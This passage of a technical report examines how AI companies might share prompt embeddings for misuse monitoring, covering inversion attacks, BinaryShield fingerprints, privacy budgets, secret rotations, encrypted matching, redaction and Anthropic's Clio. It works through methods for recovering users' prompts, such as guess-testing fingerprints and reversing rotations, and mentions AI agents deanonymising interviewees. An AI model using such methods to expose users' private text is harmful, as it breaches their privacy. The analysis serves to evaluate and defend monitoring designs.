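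Seputis and colleagues also didn't retrain the inverter. They warn that an attacker who knows about the rounding could train on rounded vectors or try to remove the error. A vector of 768 numbers at 8 bits each still has 6,144 bits, over 11 times what a 32-token text needs. In a related setting, *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2025) tested an inverter trained to recover prompts from a language model's internal vectors. Rounding the model's parameters to 8 or even 4 bits hardly affected the attack.

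*Understanding and Mitigating the Threat of Vec2Text to Dense Retrieval Systems* (Zhuang, Koopman and colleagues, 2024) reports an even larger effect from product quantisation, which divides a vector into parts and replaces each part with the number of the closest entry in a list of 256 typical values, called a codebook. With 768 parts, BLEU fell from 70.7 to 1.9, while the share of questions with an answer in the top ten search results stayed at about 75%.

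However, with 768 parts, each part is a single number, so this is again just rounding to 256 values. When Zhuang and colleagues used 256 parts of three numbers each, which is coarser, BLEU was slightly higher, at 2.3. They describe the compressed embeddings as having 768 and 256 dimensions, so they may have given the inverter the numbers of the codebook entries instead of the values they stand for. Entry numbers are arbitrary labels, but a matching partner could look up their values in the codebook.

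Their test of shorter vectors is easier to interpret. They trained an encoder to produce 256 numbers instead of 768 and retrained vec2text for it. Exact recovery fell from 31.9% to 3.5%, and the top-ten search score fell from 74.8% to 73.1%. The attack still reached a token F1 of 57, so it recovered many of the words.

### One bit per number

The coarsest rounding keeps only the sign of each number, writing 1 if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The two lock-picking prompts in the first section had the vectors (2, 1, 2) and (2, 2, 1), so both become 111. The lemon cake recipe, (1, 2, −2), becomes 110. Systems compare these codes by Hamming distance, which is the number of positions where two codes differ. The distance is 0 between the two lock-picking prompts and 1 between either of them and the recipe.

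For long vectors, the number of bits that differ between two sign codes gives a fair estimate of the angle between the original vectors. If the angle is θ radians and the dimensions behave like random directions, about θ/π of the bits differ. A cosine similarity of 0.9 means an angle of 0.451 radians, so about 14% of the bits differ, or about 110 out of 768.

Sign codes remain useful for monitoring tasks such as clustering. Kuffo and Boncz, of the Dutch research institute CWI, found that clustering with one-bit codes came within 1% of ideal quality for search. In *Spruce* (2026), a 128-bit code from a model trained to produce such codes gave better search results than a 768-bit sign code on three of four collections.

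SimHash, an older method, makes a code directly from a text's words. It assigns each word a fixed string of random-looking bits, then sets each bit of the text's code to the most common value at that position across the words' strings. Texts that share most of their words get similar codes, but SimHash treats "steal" and "theft" as unrelated.

### How BinaryShield works

BinaryShield, the Microsoft design described earlier, turns prompts into fingerprints, which are short codes that services can compare without exchanging the text. When one service flags a suspicious prompt, the system takes these steps:

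1. Microsoft's Presidio software replaces names, organisations, account numbers and similar details with placeholders such as [PERSON] and [ACCOUNT].
2. An encoder turns the redacted text into a vector.
3. The system keeps only the sign of each number.
4. It flips each bit at random with probability 1/(e^α + 1), where α is a privacy setting. A smaller α means more flips.
5. It sends the result to the other services, along with the tools the model used and the region. They compare it with fingerprints of their own logged prompts and report only how many lie within a chosen Hamming distance.

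Step 4 is randomised response, which survey researchers proposed in the 1960s for embarrassing questions. If everyone gives a false answer with a known probability, the researchers can't be sure that any single answer is true, but they can still estimate the true average.

Gill and colleagues tested whether fingerprints could match reworded attacks. They had GPT-4o replace one to 20 words in known attacks, or paraphrase the whole text. With 20 words replaced and α = 2, BinaryShield's F1 score was 0.99 and SimHash's was 0.96. On full paraphrases, the scores were 0.94 and 0.77.

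The 0.94 comes from a test with equal numbers of matching and unrelated pairs, which is far from real traffic. BinaryShield's precision was 0.92 and its recall was 0.95, so it accepted about 95 of every 100 matching pairs and eight of every 100 unrelated pairs. If the second rate held, comparing one attack's fingerprint with a log of 100,000 innocent prompts would produce about 8,000 false matches. Gill and colleagues also chose the distance threshold that worked best on the same test data, and they say it may not carry over to other attacks.

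Their larger test ranks the logged prompts instead of using a threshold. They hid paraphrased attacks among real conversations from WildChat, making 100,000 prompts in total, and searched for each attack with the fingerprint of a related one. The right prompt came first in 79.2% of searches and in the top five in 92.9%, compared with 85.3% and 96.5% for plain embeddings. The fingerprint search took 0.38 seconds instead of 14.5. Every search had a matching prompt in the log, so the results don't show how often an analyst would waste time on a fingerprint with no match.

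This part of Gill and colleagues' paper, which they call a "real-world deployment analysis", is a simulation on public data. They don't report running BinaryShield between live services.

### What the random flips guarantee

At α = 2, each bit has an 11.9% chance of flipping. Gill and colleagues say this step gives each fingerprint a strong mathematical limit on privacy loss, but α is the privacy budget for one bit, and a fingerprint contains hundreds of bits.

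Suppose two prompts have sign codes that differ in one position. A given output is at most e² (about 7.4) times as likely from one prompt as from the other. The system flips each bit independently, so the factors multiply. If the codes differ in h positions, the limit is

(e^α)^h = e^(αh)

In the worst case, two prompts differ in all 768 bits, so ε = 2 × 768 = 1,536, which guarantees almost no privacy. Even two prompts with a cosine similarity of 0.98 would differ in about 49 bits, giving an ε of about 98.

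The fingerprints in the larger test were apparently longer. Gill and colleagues used OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large for that test, and 100,000 fingerprints took up about 37 megabytes, or roughly 3,072 bits each. At that length, the worst-case ε would be 6,144.

A strong privacy guarantee for the whole code would make it almost useless for search. In *Pointing the Way, Hiding the Destination*, Hua, Chen and colleagues (2026) set randomised response to a total ε of 16 for codes of 256 or 512 bits. For the 256-bit codes, this meant flipping 46.1% of the bits, close to the 50% that would make a code completely random. A system using these codes to shortlist 3,000 documents kept only 5.7% of the original search quality.

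ε limits the worst case, so a large value doesn't prove that an attack will work. Hua and colleagues point out that the 2020 US census used an ε of 19.61 and that attacks can fail where the formal guarantee is loose. A fingerprint's privacy therefore has to be tested.

Gill and colleagues make a reasonable case for their design. The system redacts names first and shares only prompts that a detector has flagged, and the flips add protection to a code that has already lost most of the vector's detail. They intend α = 2 to 2.5 for sharing inside one organisation that has other safeguards, and recommend that each organisation choose its own setting. They state that their evaluation "does not assess resistance to reconstruction attacks".

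Their threat model covers someone who sends malicious prompts and can't see any fingerprints, so it leaves out a curious employee at a service that receives fingerprints. Reporting only the number of matches protects the receiving services' users, but not the user whose fingerprint the sending service shared.

### Testing a guess against a fingerprint

A receiver with the same redaction software and encoder can compute the sign code of any guessed text and count how many bits differ from the fingerprint. If the guess is right, only the randomly flipped bits differ, about 92 out of 768 at α = 2. Gill and colleagues found that unrelated random codes differ in about 384 bits, with a standard deviation of 14. The right guess is therefore about 21 standard deviations closer to the fingerprint than the average random code.

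Real texts are more alike than random codes. If the guess and the true text have sign codes that differ in h bits, and each bit flips with probability q, the expected distance from the guess to the fingerprint is

768q + h(1 − 2q)

The table uses the angle rule from above to estimate h:

| Similarity of the guess to the true text | Bits that differ before flipping | Expected distance at α = 2 | Expected distance at α = 1 |
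|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (right guess) | 0 | 92 | 207 |
| 0.98 | 49 | 129 | 229 |
| 0.9 | 110 | 176 | 257 |
| 0.7 | 194 | 240 | 296 |
| 0 | 384 | 384 | 384 |

At α = 2, the distance typically varies by about 9 bits in either direction. A receiver that accepted anything within 120 bits would find about 99.9% of exact matches and almost never accept a text with a similarity of 0.9 or less. It would sometimes accept a text with a similarity of 0.98, and close variants therefore need a different test.

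Suppose a detector wrongly flags "Write to Helen Marsh's manager and explain that she needs time off for epilepsy." Redaction replaces the name with a placeholder, so the receiver can't test for Helen Marsh. But Gill and colleagues don't list illnesses among the categories to redact, so "epilepsy" would probably remain. A receiver that knows the template could try 200 illnesses and choose the one that gives the smallest distance.

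Only the bits where two candidates differ can affect which one is closer. If the right illness and a wrong one differ in 49 bits, the wrong one is closer only if at least 25 of those bits flip. At α = 2, the chance of that is less than one in a billion. Even with only ten differing bits, the receiver would choose correctly about 99.8% of the time.

The receiver would learn that somebody asked for a letter about epilepsy. It could identify that person only from details the redaction missed or from other information, such as the region and tools that come with the fingerprint.

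#### The cost of more flips

A smaller α makes it harder to test guesses, but harms the monitoring more. Gill and colleagues searched for attacks among 50,000 prompts at different settings:

| α | Bits flipped | Right prompt came first | Right prompt in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain embeddings | None | 86.0% | 96.6% |
| 1.5 | 18% | 72.6% | 89.9% |
| 1.25 | 22% | 62.4% | 82.8% |
| 1 | 27% | 44.1% | 64.9% |
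| 0.75 | 32% | 14.2% | 26.2% |

At α = 1, the system put the right prompt first about half as often as plain embeddings did. In the epilepsy example, a wrong illness that differed in 49 bits would rank above the right one about once in 3,550 times. With 199 wrong illnesses on the list, the right one would still come first at least 94% of the time.

The curious receiver has an advantage over a normal BinaryShield search because it can leave out the random flips on its own side. In a normal search, both codes contain flips, because each service fingerprints its logged prompts with the same technique. At α = 1, two fingerprints of the same text differ in about 302 bits on average, not far below the 384 for random codes. If the receiver guesses the text correctly, its unflipped code differs from the fingerprint in only about 207 bits on average. The normal search also has to find paraphrases,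 whereas the candidate test uses the exact wording.

At α = 0.1, the system never ranked the right prompt first. If those codes had 3,072 bits, a right guess would differ from the fingerprint in about 1,459 bits and a random code in about 1,536, a gap of nearly three standard deviations. That could be enough to support a suspicion about a specific prompt, but not to find the right prompt in a long list.

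The design also flips a new random set of bits each time it fingerprints a prompt, so repeated releases weaken the protection, as they do with Gaussian noise. With five fingerprints of the same text, a majority vote on each bit would reduce the number of wrong bits at α = 2 from 92 to about 11. Hua and colleagues avoid this in their own system by reusing the first code for repeated searches.

### Recovering text from binary codes

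Testing a candidate prompt against a fingerprint requires a good guess at the prompt. Recovering an unknown prompt from a fingerprint is harder, and there is little evidence on how well it works.

Gill and colleagues argue that many different vectors share each sign code, which makes the original vector hard to infer. This is true, but a receiver wants the text, and far fewer texts than vectors are plausible. A 768-bit code has more than the 543 bits that a 32-token text needs at most. Random flips lower the limit, because a bit that flips with probability q can carry at most

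1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

bits of information. A whole fingerprint can then carry about 363 bits at α = 2 and 123 bits at α = 1. At 17 bits per token, that is enough for about 21 and 7 arbitrary tokens, and ordinary English needs fewer bits because many words are predictable. An encoder doesn't pack text this efficiently, so the limits don't show how much a receiver would recover. They do show that at α = 2 a fingerprint isn't too small to identify a short prompt.

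*A Survey on Deep Text Hashing* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of methods that produce binary codes by training an encoder together with a decoder, which predicts the text's words from the encoder's output. The aim is to make similar texts easy to find, but the training also rewards representations from which a decoder can recover the words.

Hua and colleagues ran the most relevant attacks. They trained a model to produce 256-bit codes for search, then attacked the codes in two ways. First, they used the search method ZSinvert, with Hamming distance in place of cosine similarity. A language model kept 50 candidate texts at a time and improved them over six rounds. A 256-bit code allows only 257 different similarity scores, so the search gets less guidance than it would from a full vector. The second attack used GEIA, an older method that writes a sentence in a single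 pass. They trained it on pairs of texts and their codes, so it was adapted to the protection.

They report that the codes reduced leakage even without noise, and that adding noise reduced it further. In one example, the attack on a full vector recovered an organisation's name, its nonprofit status and what it did. The attack produced a text about a banking organisation from the 256-bit code, and an unrelated passage about geography from a noisy code.

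This is encouraging for short, trained codes, but BinaryShield's fingerprints are three to 12 times as long. A matching partner could also train a version of vec2text that corrects its guesses using binary codes, and neither attack used one. Elaasar and Lopes recovered about a quarter of short instructions exactly from the full vectors of text-embedding-3-small, a smaller model in the same OpenAI series. Repeating that test with sign codes, with and without flips, would show how much protection the rounding gives.

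Hua and colleagues also found that it is better for the sender to add noise before taking the signs. Randomised response flips every bit with the same probability, whether the original number was 0.0001 or 0.2. Noise added before taking the signs mostly changes bits whose numbers were close to zero, which carry little information about the text. With two kinds of noise at ε = 16, their system kept 99.2% of its search quality using a shortlist of 1,000 or 2,000 documents.

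That ε applies only to vectors pointing in nearly the same direction, about as close as two codes that differ in one bit. The guarantee weakens as prompts become less alike, and Hua and colleagues say that prompts on different topics remain distinguishable. Their system also reaches this search quality only by rescoring the shortlist with the clean vector, which it sends in encrypted form. A monitoring partner that received only the noisy code couldn't do this rescoring.

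## Secret transformations, trained filters and encrypted matching

Noise and rounding make a vector less precise, but anyone who has it can still compare it with others. A sender could instead transform its vectors with a secret key, train a model to remove information about the wording from them, or encrypt them. Of these three, only encryption offers a guarantee that doesn't depend on which attacks researchers have tried, and it doesn't cover what participants learn from the answers they are allowed to see.

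### Secret scaling and rotation

The simplest secret transformation, proposed by Zhuang and colleagues, multiplies every vector by a factor that only the user knows. With a factor of 5, the lock-picking prompt's vector (2, 1, 2) becomes (10, 5, 10). But Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases*, point out that normalising a vector, or dividing it by its own length, cancels the factor. Both vectors become (2/3, 1/3, 2/3), so an attacker doesn't need to know the factor.

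A secret rotation changes the vector's direction as well. In two dimensions, a sender might use this rule:

(x, y) → (0.6x − 0.8y, 0.8x + 0.6y)

| Text | Original vector | Rotated vector |
|---|---|---|
| "How to pick a lock" | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| "Ways to open a lock" | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1) |

The cosine similarity of the two texts is 0.8 before and after the rotation. Rotation preserves every similarity, so matching and clustering work as before, but an inverter trained on the original vectors produces nonsense from the rotated ones.

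Suppose an attacker knows that the first rotated vector belongs to "How to pick a lock". They embed that text, get (1, 0), and see that the rotation turned it into (0.6, 0.8). Those are the two numbers in the rule, so they can write down its reverse:

(x, y) → (0.6x + 0.8y, −0.8x + 0.6y)

This turns (0, 1) back into (0.8, 0.6), the vector of the text the attacker didn't know. Vectors with more dimensions require more known pairs, because each pair reveals the rotation's effect on only one direction. The attacker fits the rotation to the pairs much as ALGEN fits its linear map.

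*SHARD* (Kurilenko, 2026) tested a system that halves the number of values in each vector and then rotates the shortened vectors. The attack recovered the rotation using about as many known pairs as there were values in each shortened vector, which would be 384 for vectors that started with 768. Using a reference collection that overlapped the protected one, it then identified the right paragraph 99.8% of the time.

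More elaborate transformations have the same weakness. In *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality*, Nouyep, Puys and Salva (2026) studied systems that use secret transformations to keep groups of documents apart in a shared database. The transformations stopped users from retrieving other groups' documents in normal searches, but a user with a few hundred pairs of original and transformed vectors could recover the original embeddings.

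A database host without any pairs has a harder problem, but not necessarily an impossible one. The mini-vec2vec method matched two encoders by fitting a rotation to about 26,000 unpaired vectors from each. A host that knew the encoder could try the same method on a rotated feed.

A matching partner needs the key to rotate its own prompt vectors, so it can also reverse the rotation on the sender's vectors and run any of the attacks that work on plain vectors. If the sender kept the key and rotated vectors for the partner on request, the partner could submit about 768 of its own and calculate the key from the results.

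Chakraborttii and colleagues warn that a thief with access to the server could also read the key from its configuration files. They rotated 500 deleted vectors and ran vec2text on them. The ROUGE-L score was 0.073 with the rotation in place and 0.215 after they reversed it.

Kurilenko tries to limit the damage by sorting vectors into groups and giving each group its own key. Part of every vector stays unprotected so that the system can find the right group. In one test, hiding the key lowered vec2text's token F1 from 66.5 to 24.2, but a longer unprotected part and eight known pairs reversed much of that drop. Even after the keys were changed, an attack could link old and new copies of the database. It used the unprotected part and the length of the rest to match at least 99.96% of the records that appeared in both.

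Lengths can reveal even more when a client sends one vector per token. *Privacy from Symmetry* (Yukhimchuk, Shulga and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that rotates token vectors before sending them to a hosted language model. The researchers found that an attacker could identify nearly every token from its vector's length alone, unless the client had first retrained its token vectors. This attack wouldn't work on sentence embeddings that all have length 1, but a receiver could still see which prompts were similar or identical.

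### Training the wording out of a vector

A sender could also try to remove the details an inverter uses and keep those the monitoring needs. Song and Raghunathan did this by training an encoder against a simulated attacker:

min over Φ, max over A: λ log P_A(words of x | Φ(x)) − log P_Φ(neighbour of x | x)

Φ is the encoder and A is the attacker, which tries to predict the words of a sentence x from its vector. Training adjusts A to improve these predictions and Φ to make them worse. The last term rewards the encoder for recognising which sentence appeared next to x, which keeps the vectors useful. The number λ sets the weight given to hiding the words.

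They report that this reduced inversion by 30%. A version that hid the author instead of the words reduced authorship inference by 80%. Hiding the words lowered scores on four classification tasks, while hiding the author hardly affected them. This makes sense because an encoder can discard an author's style without losing the meaning, which depends on the words.

They did train new authorship classifiers on the protected vectors, with 10 or 50 labelled sentences per author. But they tested inversion only with the early bag-of-words attacks, so the 30% reduction doesn't show how well the encoder would resist vec2text.

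#### Eguard

Eguard leaves the encoder unchanged and adds a second network that converts each vector into a safer one of the same length. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Privacy Risks in LLM Embeddings from Embedding Inversion*, train this filter to reduce the mutual information between the text and the vector, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The training also rewards good performance on chosen tasks, such as classifying sentiment.

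The formula they print has the signs the wrong way round:

maximise α I(x; e′) − I(e′; y)

Here x is the text, e′ is the filtered vector, y is the correct answer to the task, I is mutual information and α is a weight. As written, the formula would make the vector reveal more of the text and less of the answer. The paper's results suggest that the actual training did the opposite, but anyone rebuilding the filter from the paper would have to correct the formula.

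These are the results with the T5 encoder. The attack column gives the token F1 of an inverter based on GPT-2.

| Task | Attack without filter | Attack with filter | Task score without filter | Task score with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 93.9 | 4.8 | 94.3 | 93.8 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 96.5 | 5.4 | 81.4 | 81.8 |
| Finding a similar question | 98.2 | 3.6 | 96.9 | 96.7 |
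| Summarising | 95.2 | 3.6 | 39.6 | 38.3 |

Liu and colleagues also tested attackers who had the filter. An inverter trained on a large set of filtered vectors reached an F1 of about 6%, and a network trained to reverse the filter recovered less than 8% of the tokens. Both tests used only the sentiment data, and neither attack used vec2text's correction steps.

The F1 scores are suspiciously low. ALGEN got ROUGE-L scores of 7 and 12 from random vectors, and token F1 can't be lower than ROUGE-L on the same texts. The comparison is rough because the collections differ, but an attack that does worse than fluent guessing may have failed to train. The filtered vectors still identified the most similar question 96.7% of the time, so they must contain a lot of information about the text.

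A candidate test would probably still work, since a partner with the encoder and the filter can run its guesses through both. The filter protects less well with a different encoder, and training it requires examples of the tasks it must support. A monitoring team would have to retrain it for misuse detection and test it against attacks again.

#### Pooled vectors with noise

Yoon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model*, designed a filter for users who want answers from a hosted language model without sending it their prompts. The user's computer turns the prompt into one vector per token, averages each block of four vectors, adds noise and sends the results to the host. The host trains its model to answer from these noisy averages.

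With noise, an 8-billion-parameter model answered 73% of questions correctly on three sets of medical and legal questions, compared with 93% without noise. In the medical set used for the main attack, the inverter's ROUGE-L stayed below 0.25. The inverter recovered 10% of the symptoms and less than 1% of the ages.

But the inverter in that test had been trained on vectors without noise. In an appendix, Yoon and colleagues trained an inverter on noisy vectors, and it reached 0.34 in one setting at the same noise level. That inverter still wrote text in a single pass, without a denoiser or correction steps.

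The formal guarantee is also weak. Each vector has an ε of 75, which allows a worst-case privacy loss of 150. These losses add up across vectors, and a prompt of 106 tokens produces 27 of them, so the limit on privacy loss for the whole prompt is 27 × 150 = 4,050. A misuse classifier could be trained on such vectors, but the sender would be sharing 27 vectors instead of one.

#### Shadow queries

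Feng and colleagues replace the document's vector with the vectors of ten "shadow queries", which are questions or search phrases that the document could answer. A language model writes the queries, and the database stores their vectors in random order. A search for the document finds one of its queries, and a separate list links that query to the document. The method uses no encryption and has no formal guarantee.

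Search quality changed little: NDCG@10 ranged from 0.075 lower to 0.038 higher than with ordinary vectors. On a collection of scientific abstracts, vec2text's ROUGE-1 score, which measures single-word overlap with the original text, fell from 0.94 to 0.28. Adding noise at σ = 0.01 lowered it only to 0.36.

However, Feng and colleagues compared the recovered text with the original document, not with the shadow query. On the same collection, the shadow queries had an average ROUGE-1 of only 0.29 with their documents. An attack that recovered every query perfectly would therefore score about 0.29, so one that scored 0.28 may have recovered most of them.

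The queries can be just as sensitive as the document. For an abstract about the protein TSPAN7, one query was "Does TSPAN7 overexpression reduce tumor burden in multiple myeloma?" The earlier prompt about Helen Marsh might become the query "reporting theft by charity treasurer Helen Marsh", which would expose the same secret.

The researchers also tested a stronger attack, in which the attacker knew the method. The attacker took one stored vector and the nine most similar to it, inverted all ten, and asked a language model to reconstruct the document. The average ROUGE-1 rose to 0.34, and the highest for any collection was 0.45. The researchers don't describe training a new inverter on short queries, which would probably help the attacker.

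### Matching without exchanging vectors

Cryptography can protect a vector from a party that helps compare it. With homomorphic encryption, a computer can calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Suppose a company wants to compare its lock-picking prompt, (2, 1, 2), with a partner's logged prompt, (2, 2, 1):

1. The company encrypts its three numbers and sends them to the partner.
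2. The partner multiplies the encrypted numbers by 2, 2 and 1 and adds the results. This produces an encrypted 8.
3. The company decrypts the 8 and divides it by the vectors' lengths to get the similarity, 8/9.

The partner learns that the company made a query but can't see the query vector or the score. The company learns the score but doesn't see the partner's vector directly.

Encrypted matching can be accurate enough for search. Kurilenko rescored shortlists of documents using CKKS, a common scheme for approximate arithmetic on encrypted data. The largest error in a score was about 0.000002, and the top result never changed. However, the server still stores document vectors protected only by secret rotations, and its operator can see which documents are on each shortlist. Encrypting both the query and document vectors would hide more, but Kurilenko considers it too resource-intensive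 for searching a million documents.

The main drawback of encrypted matching is the bandwidth it needs. At a common setting, a CKKS ciphertext (an encrypted message) contains two lists of 8,192 numbers at 200 bits each and takes about 0.4 megabytes, while an unencrypted vector of 768 numbers takes 3 kilobytes. If every score came back in its own ciphertext of that size, comparing one prompt with a log of 100,000 would require transferring about 41 gigabytes. One ciphertext can hold 4,096 scores, so perfect packing would reduce this to about 10 megabytes but require more computation.

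When Kurilenko packed the queries more tightly, uploads shrank by 74% to 87%, but the median response time rose by 14% to 26%. Each candidate's score still came back in a separate ciphertext.

#### Private set intersection

In private set intersection, two parties find out which items they have in common without showing each other the rest. A common method relies on powers that are easy to calculate and hard to reverse. Here is a toy version that keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23:

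- Both parties have a prompt whose code is 4. The company's secret number is 3, and the partner's is 5.
- The company sends 4³, which leaves 18. The partner raises 18 to the power 5, which leaves 3.
- The partner sends 4⁵, which leaves 12. The company raises 12 to the power 3, which also leaves 3.

The results are the same, so the prompts match. A prompt with the code 9 would produce 6. Real systems use numbers so large that neither party can work out the other's secret.

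This finds only exact matches, so it misses a reworded attack, which has a different code. To find near matches, the parties could cut each 768-bit sign code into 48 pieces of 16 bits and count how many match. Two prompts with a cosine similarity of 0.9 differ in about 14% of their bits, so each piece matches with probability 0.856¹⁶, or about 8%. The chance that at least one piece matches is then about 98%, compared with 0.07% for unrelated prompts with a similarity of 0.

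The data transfer and computation would be moderate. With a widely used elliptic curve, each piece takes 32 bytes, so 100,000 prompts would need about 154 megabytes in each direction. Each piece goes through two calculations of roughly 50 microseconds each, so processing all the prompts would take about eight minutes on one processor core.

But a 16-bit piece has only 65,536 possible values. A dishonest partner could submit every value for each of the 48 positions, as many pieces as 65,536 real prompts would produce. If the system groups pieces by prompt to count matches, the partner would learn the complete sign code of every prompt in the other party's set without breaking the encryption.

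#### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected area of a processor that the computer's owner can't read. The chip signs a statement identifying the program running inside, which both parties can check before they send anything. They could then send encrypted prompts to the enclave, which would embed them, compare them and release only alarms, so neither party would receive the other's vectors.

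The processor works on decrypted data inside the enclave, so computation is much faster than with homomorphic encryption, but the parties have to trust the chip maker and the software. Yukhimchuk and colleagues note that enclaves depend on specific hardware and a large amount of trusted software, and that implementation flaws or patterns in timing and resource use can still reveal sensitive details.

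### Guessing through permitted queries

Encryption hides the inputs to a comparison, but a participant can still learn about the other's input from the result. In the homomorphic example, a dishonest company could encrypt (1, 0, 0) instead of a real prompt's vector. The score would be 2, the first number in the partner's vector. Two more queries would reveal the other two numbers. With vectors of 768 numbers, 768 queries would reveal every vector in the partner's log, and the partner couldn't detect this because the queries are encrypted.

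A safer system would return only whether the similarity passes a threshold. That requires extra cryptography, since homomorphic schemes such as CKKS handle addition and multiplication much more easily than comparisons. The system would still allow a candidate test, such as the earlier one with a warning letter and 1,000 employees' names. An enclave would allow the same test, because it would answer the same queries.

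Query limits help here because the participant no longer holds the vectors and must send a query for every guess. With a limit of 100 queries a month, the participant would have a 10% chance of finding the right name in the first month. Adding 200 possible illnesses would cut the chance to 0.05%. But if a right name with a wrong illness also counted as a match, the participant could find the two separately, in at most 1,200 queries. Several partners could also pool their limits.

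A limit of 100 queries would be too low for a company that wants to check 100,000 flagged prompts, and a limit high enough for that company would also allow many guesses. Strict limits therefore suit systems in which staff confirm an attack before searching for it. The parties could also require everyone to log their queries for an independent auditor.

The table assumes that a thief or curious receiver has no key and can't submit queries. The last column covers a partner that can.

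| Method | Theft of the database | A curious receiver | A curious partner who may query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret scaling | No protection | No protection | No protection |
| Secret rotation | Some, until the thief finds the key or enough known pairs | Some, but similarities stay visible | No protection |
| Adversarial training | Some against 2020 attacks, untested against vec2text | Same as for theft | Doesn't stop candidate tests |
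| Eguard | Strong in its own tests, untested against vec2text | Same as for theft | Probably doesn't stop candidate tests |
| Pooled vectors with noise | Some, with limited testing | Same as for theft | Makes guesses less certain |
| Shadow queries | Hides some wording but can reveal the main facts | Same as for theft | Makes exact matches less likely, but guesses can still score highly |
| Homomorphic scores | Protects encrypted queries, but not a database stored in plain form | Hides the query and its score | Needs yes-or-no answers and strict query limits |
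| Private set intersection | Protects the encrypted items, but not the owner's original data | Hides items that don't match | Needs strict limits on the number of items |
| Secure enclave | Protects data encrypted for the enclave | Strong if the hardware and software are sound | Needs strict query limits |

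## Sharing less than the embedded prompt

Encryption hides a prompt's vector from the receiver. A company can also send something that contains less of the prompt. The table lists four options, from most to least revealing.

| What the company sends | Monitoring it still supports | Monitoring it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| An embedding of the redacted prompt | Matching reworded attacks, clustering, hosted classifiers | Noticing that many requests concern the same named person |
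| An embedding of a machine-written summary | Grouping prompts by purpose, finding new kinds of misuse | Recognising a jailbreak by its wording |
| A classifier's label or score | Raising alarms about known kinds of misuse | Finding new kinds of misuse, checking whether an alarm was right |
| A count over many users | Following trends and sudden rises | Acting against a user, noticing rare misuse |

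### Removing names before embedding

Redaction software finds email addresses and phone numbers with pattern rules because they have a fixed form. Names don't, so tools such as Presidio, which BinaryShield uses, add a model trained to recognise names in context. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) notes that these tools can find previously unseen names but need more processing time. A company could also search for its own customers' names, but that wouldn't protect Helen Marsh, the charity treasurer in the earlier example, because somebody else typed the prompt.

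Published miss rates for chatbot prompts are hard to find. The closest figure comes from *A Comparative Study of Light-weight Language Models for PII Masking* (2025), which tested redaction models on real Discord conversations. The more robust model had an accuracy of 0.876, so about one result in eight was wrong. Those errors can include harmless words removed as well as names missed, so the miss rate may be higher or lower. People may also write differently to each other than to a chatbot. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026) used WildChat prompts only to measure false alarms, and warns that its detector can miss identifiers and shouldn't be the only protection.

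Even imperfect redaction would greatly reduce the number of names the receiver could recover. In the earlier estimate, a feed's wrongly flagged prompts contained 200 full names and the receiver recovered 178. If redaction missed one name in eight, 25 names would remain and the receiver would recover about 22.

Most names also seem unnecessary. *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (2025) looked for the least personal detail that WildChat prompts could contain without spoiling the model's answer. With GPT-4.1 nano, 135 of 152 names could be removed. But the test measured the quality of answers to users, and some monitoring depends on names. Once names are removed, ten requests for one ex-partner's address look the same as ten requests about ten different people.

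#### Identifying someone without a name

Suppose a user types "How do I report theft by the treasurer of our donkey sanctuary, Helen Marsh?" Redaction replaces the name with [PERSON]. If the vector comes with a region code and the region has only one donkey sanctuary, a receiver who recovers the rest of the sentence can find the treasurer's name on the sanctuary's website.

In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, including 125 with scientists, after removing names and other direct identifiers. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) showed that an ordinary AI agent with web search could identify some of the scientists. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) repeated the exercise and identified six. In one case, the scientist had described an unusual way of analysing data and mentioned releasing a reference resource. The agent searched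 for research abstracts matching both details, and the list of authors pointed to one person.

*AgentDoxx* (2026) reports 43 matches among all 1,250 interviews, or 3.4%. Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm them, so some may be wrong, and the searches may have missed other people. The interviewees also described their work at length, which gives a searcher far more information than a one-line prompt does. But a pasted grant application, or twenty prompts under one user code, could reveal as much as an interview.

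### Embedding a summary

A company could have a language model summarise each prompt, then embed the summary instead of the prompt. The question about Helen Marsh might become "The user wants to know how to report theft by a charity's treasurer." Her name isn't in the summary, so no attack on its vector can recover it. The summary also leaves out the exact wording, so a partner couldn't use the vector to recognise a jailbreak by its phrasing.

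The sender should still assume that a matching partner can recover the summary from its embedding. The example Clio summaries in Tamkin and colleagues' paper all begin with "The user's overall request for the assistant is to", and most are one sentence long. Trained inverters do best on short texts with familiar phrasing, so they might recover such summaries more easily than the original prompts, though nobody seems to have tested this.

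#### How Clio works

Clio is the best-documented system that analyses summaries. It embeds them but doesn't send the vectors to anyone:

1. A small model, Claude 3 Haiku, reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user asked for. It has instructions to leave out private information. Ordinary code records simple facts such as the number of messages. Tamkin and colleagues call each of these answers a facet.
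2. An encoder embeds one of the written facets, usually the description of the request or topic.
3. K-means sorts the vectors into clusters, often thousands of them.
4. Clio discards clusters with too few conversations or too few different accounts.
5. A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reads a sample of the summaries in each cluster and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
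6. A model grades each description from 1 (could identify a person or small group) to 5 (identifies nobody), and Clio removes clusters whose descriptions contain private information.
7. Claude arranges the remaining clusters under broader headings for analysts to browse.

The first steps run in a secure environment that only a few staff can enter. Other analysts see the finished descriptions and statistics, so the vectors stay inside the company. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 conversations costs about $49.

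To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations in 20 known categories and 15 languages. Clio put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set of 19,488 conversations about harmful subjects in 18 categories, it got 84% right. The researchers attribute part of the drop to Claude's tendency to avoid such subjects, which also made the artificial conversations worse. Clio received the list of broad categories in advance for both tests, so we can't infer much from the scores about how well it discovers a kind of misuse nobody has thought of.

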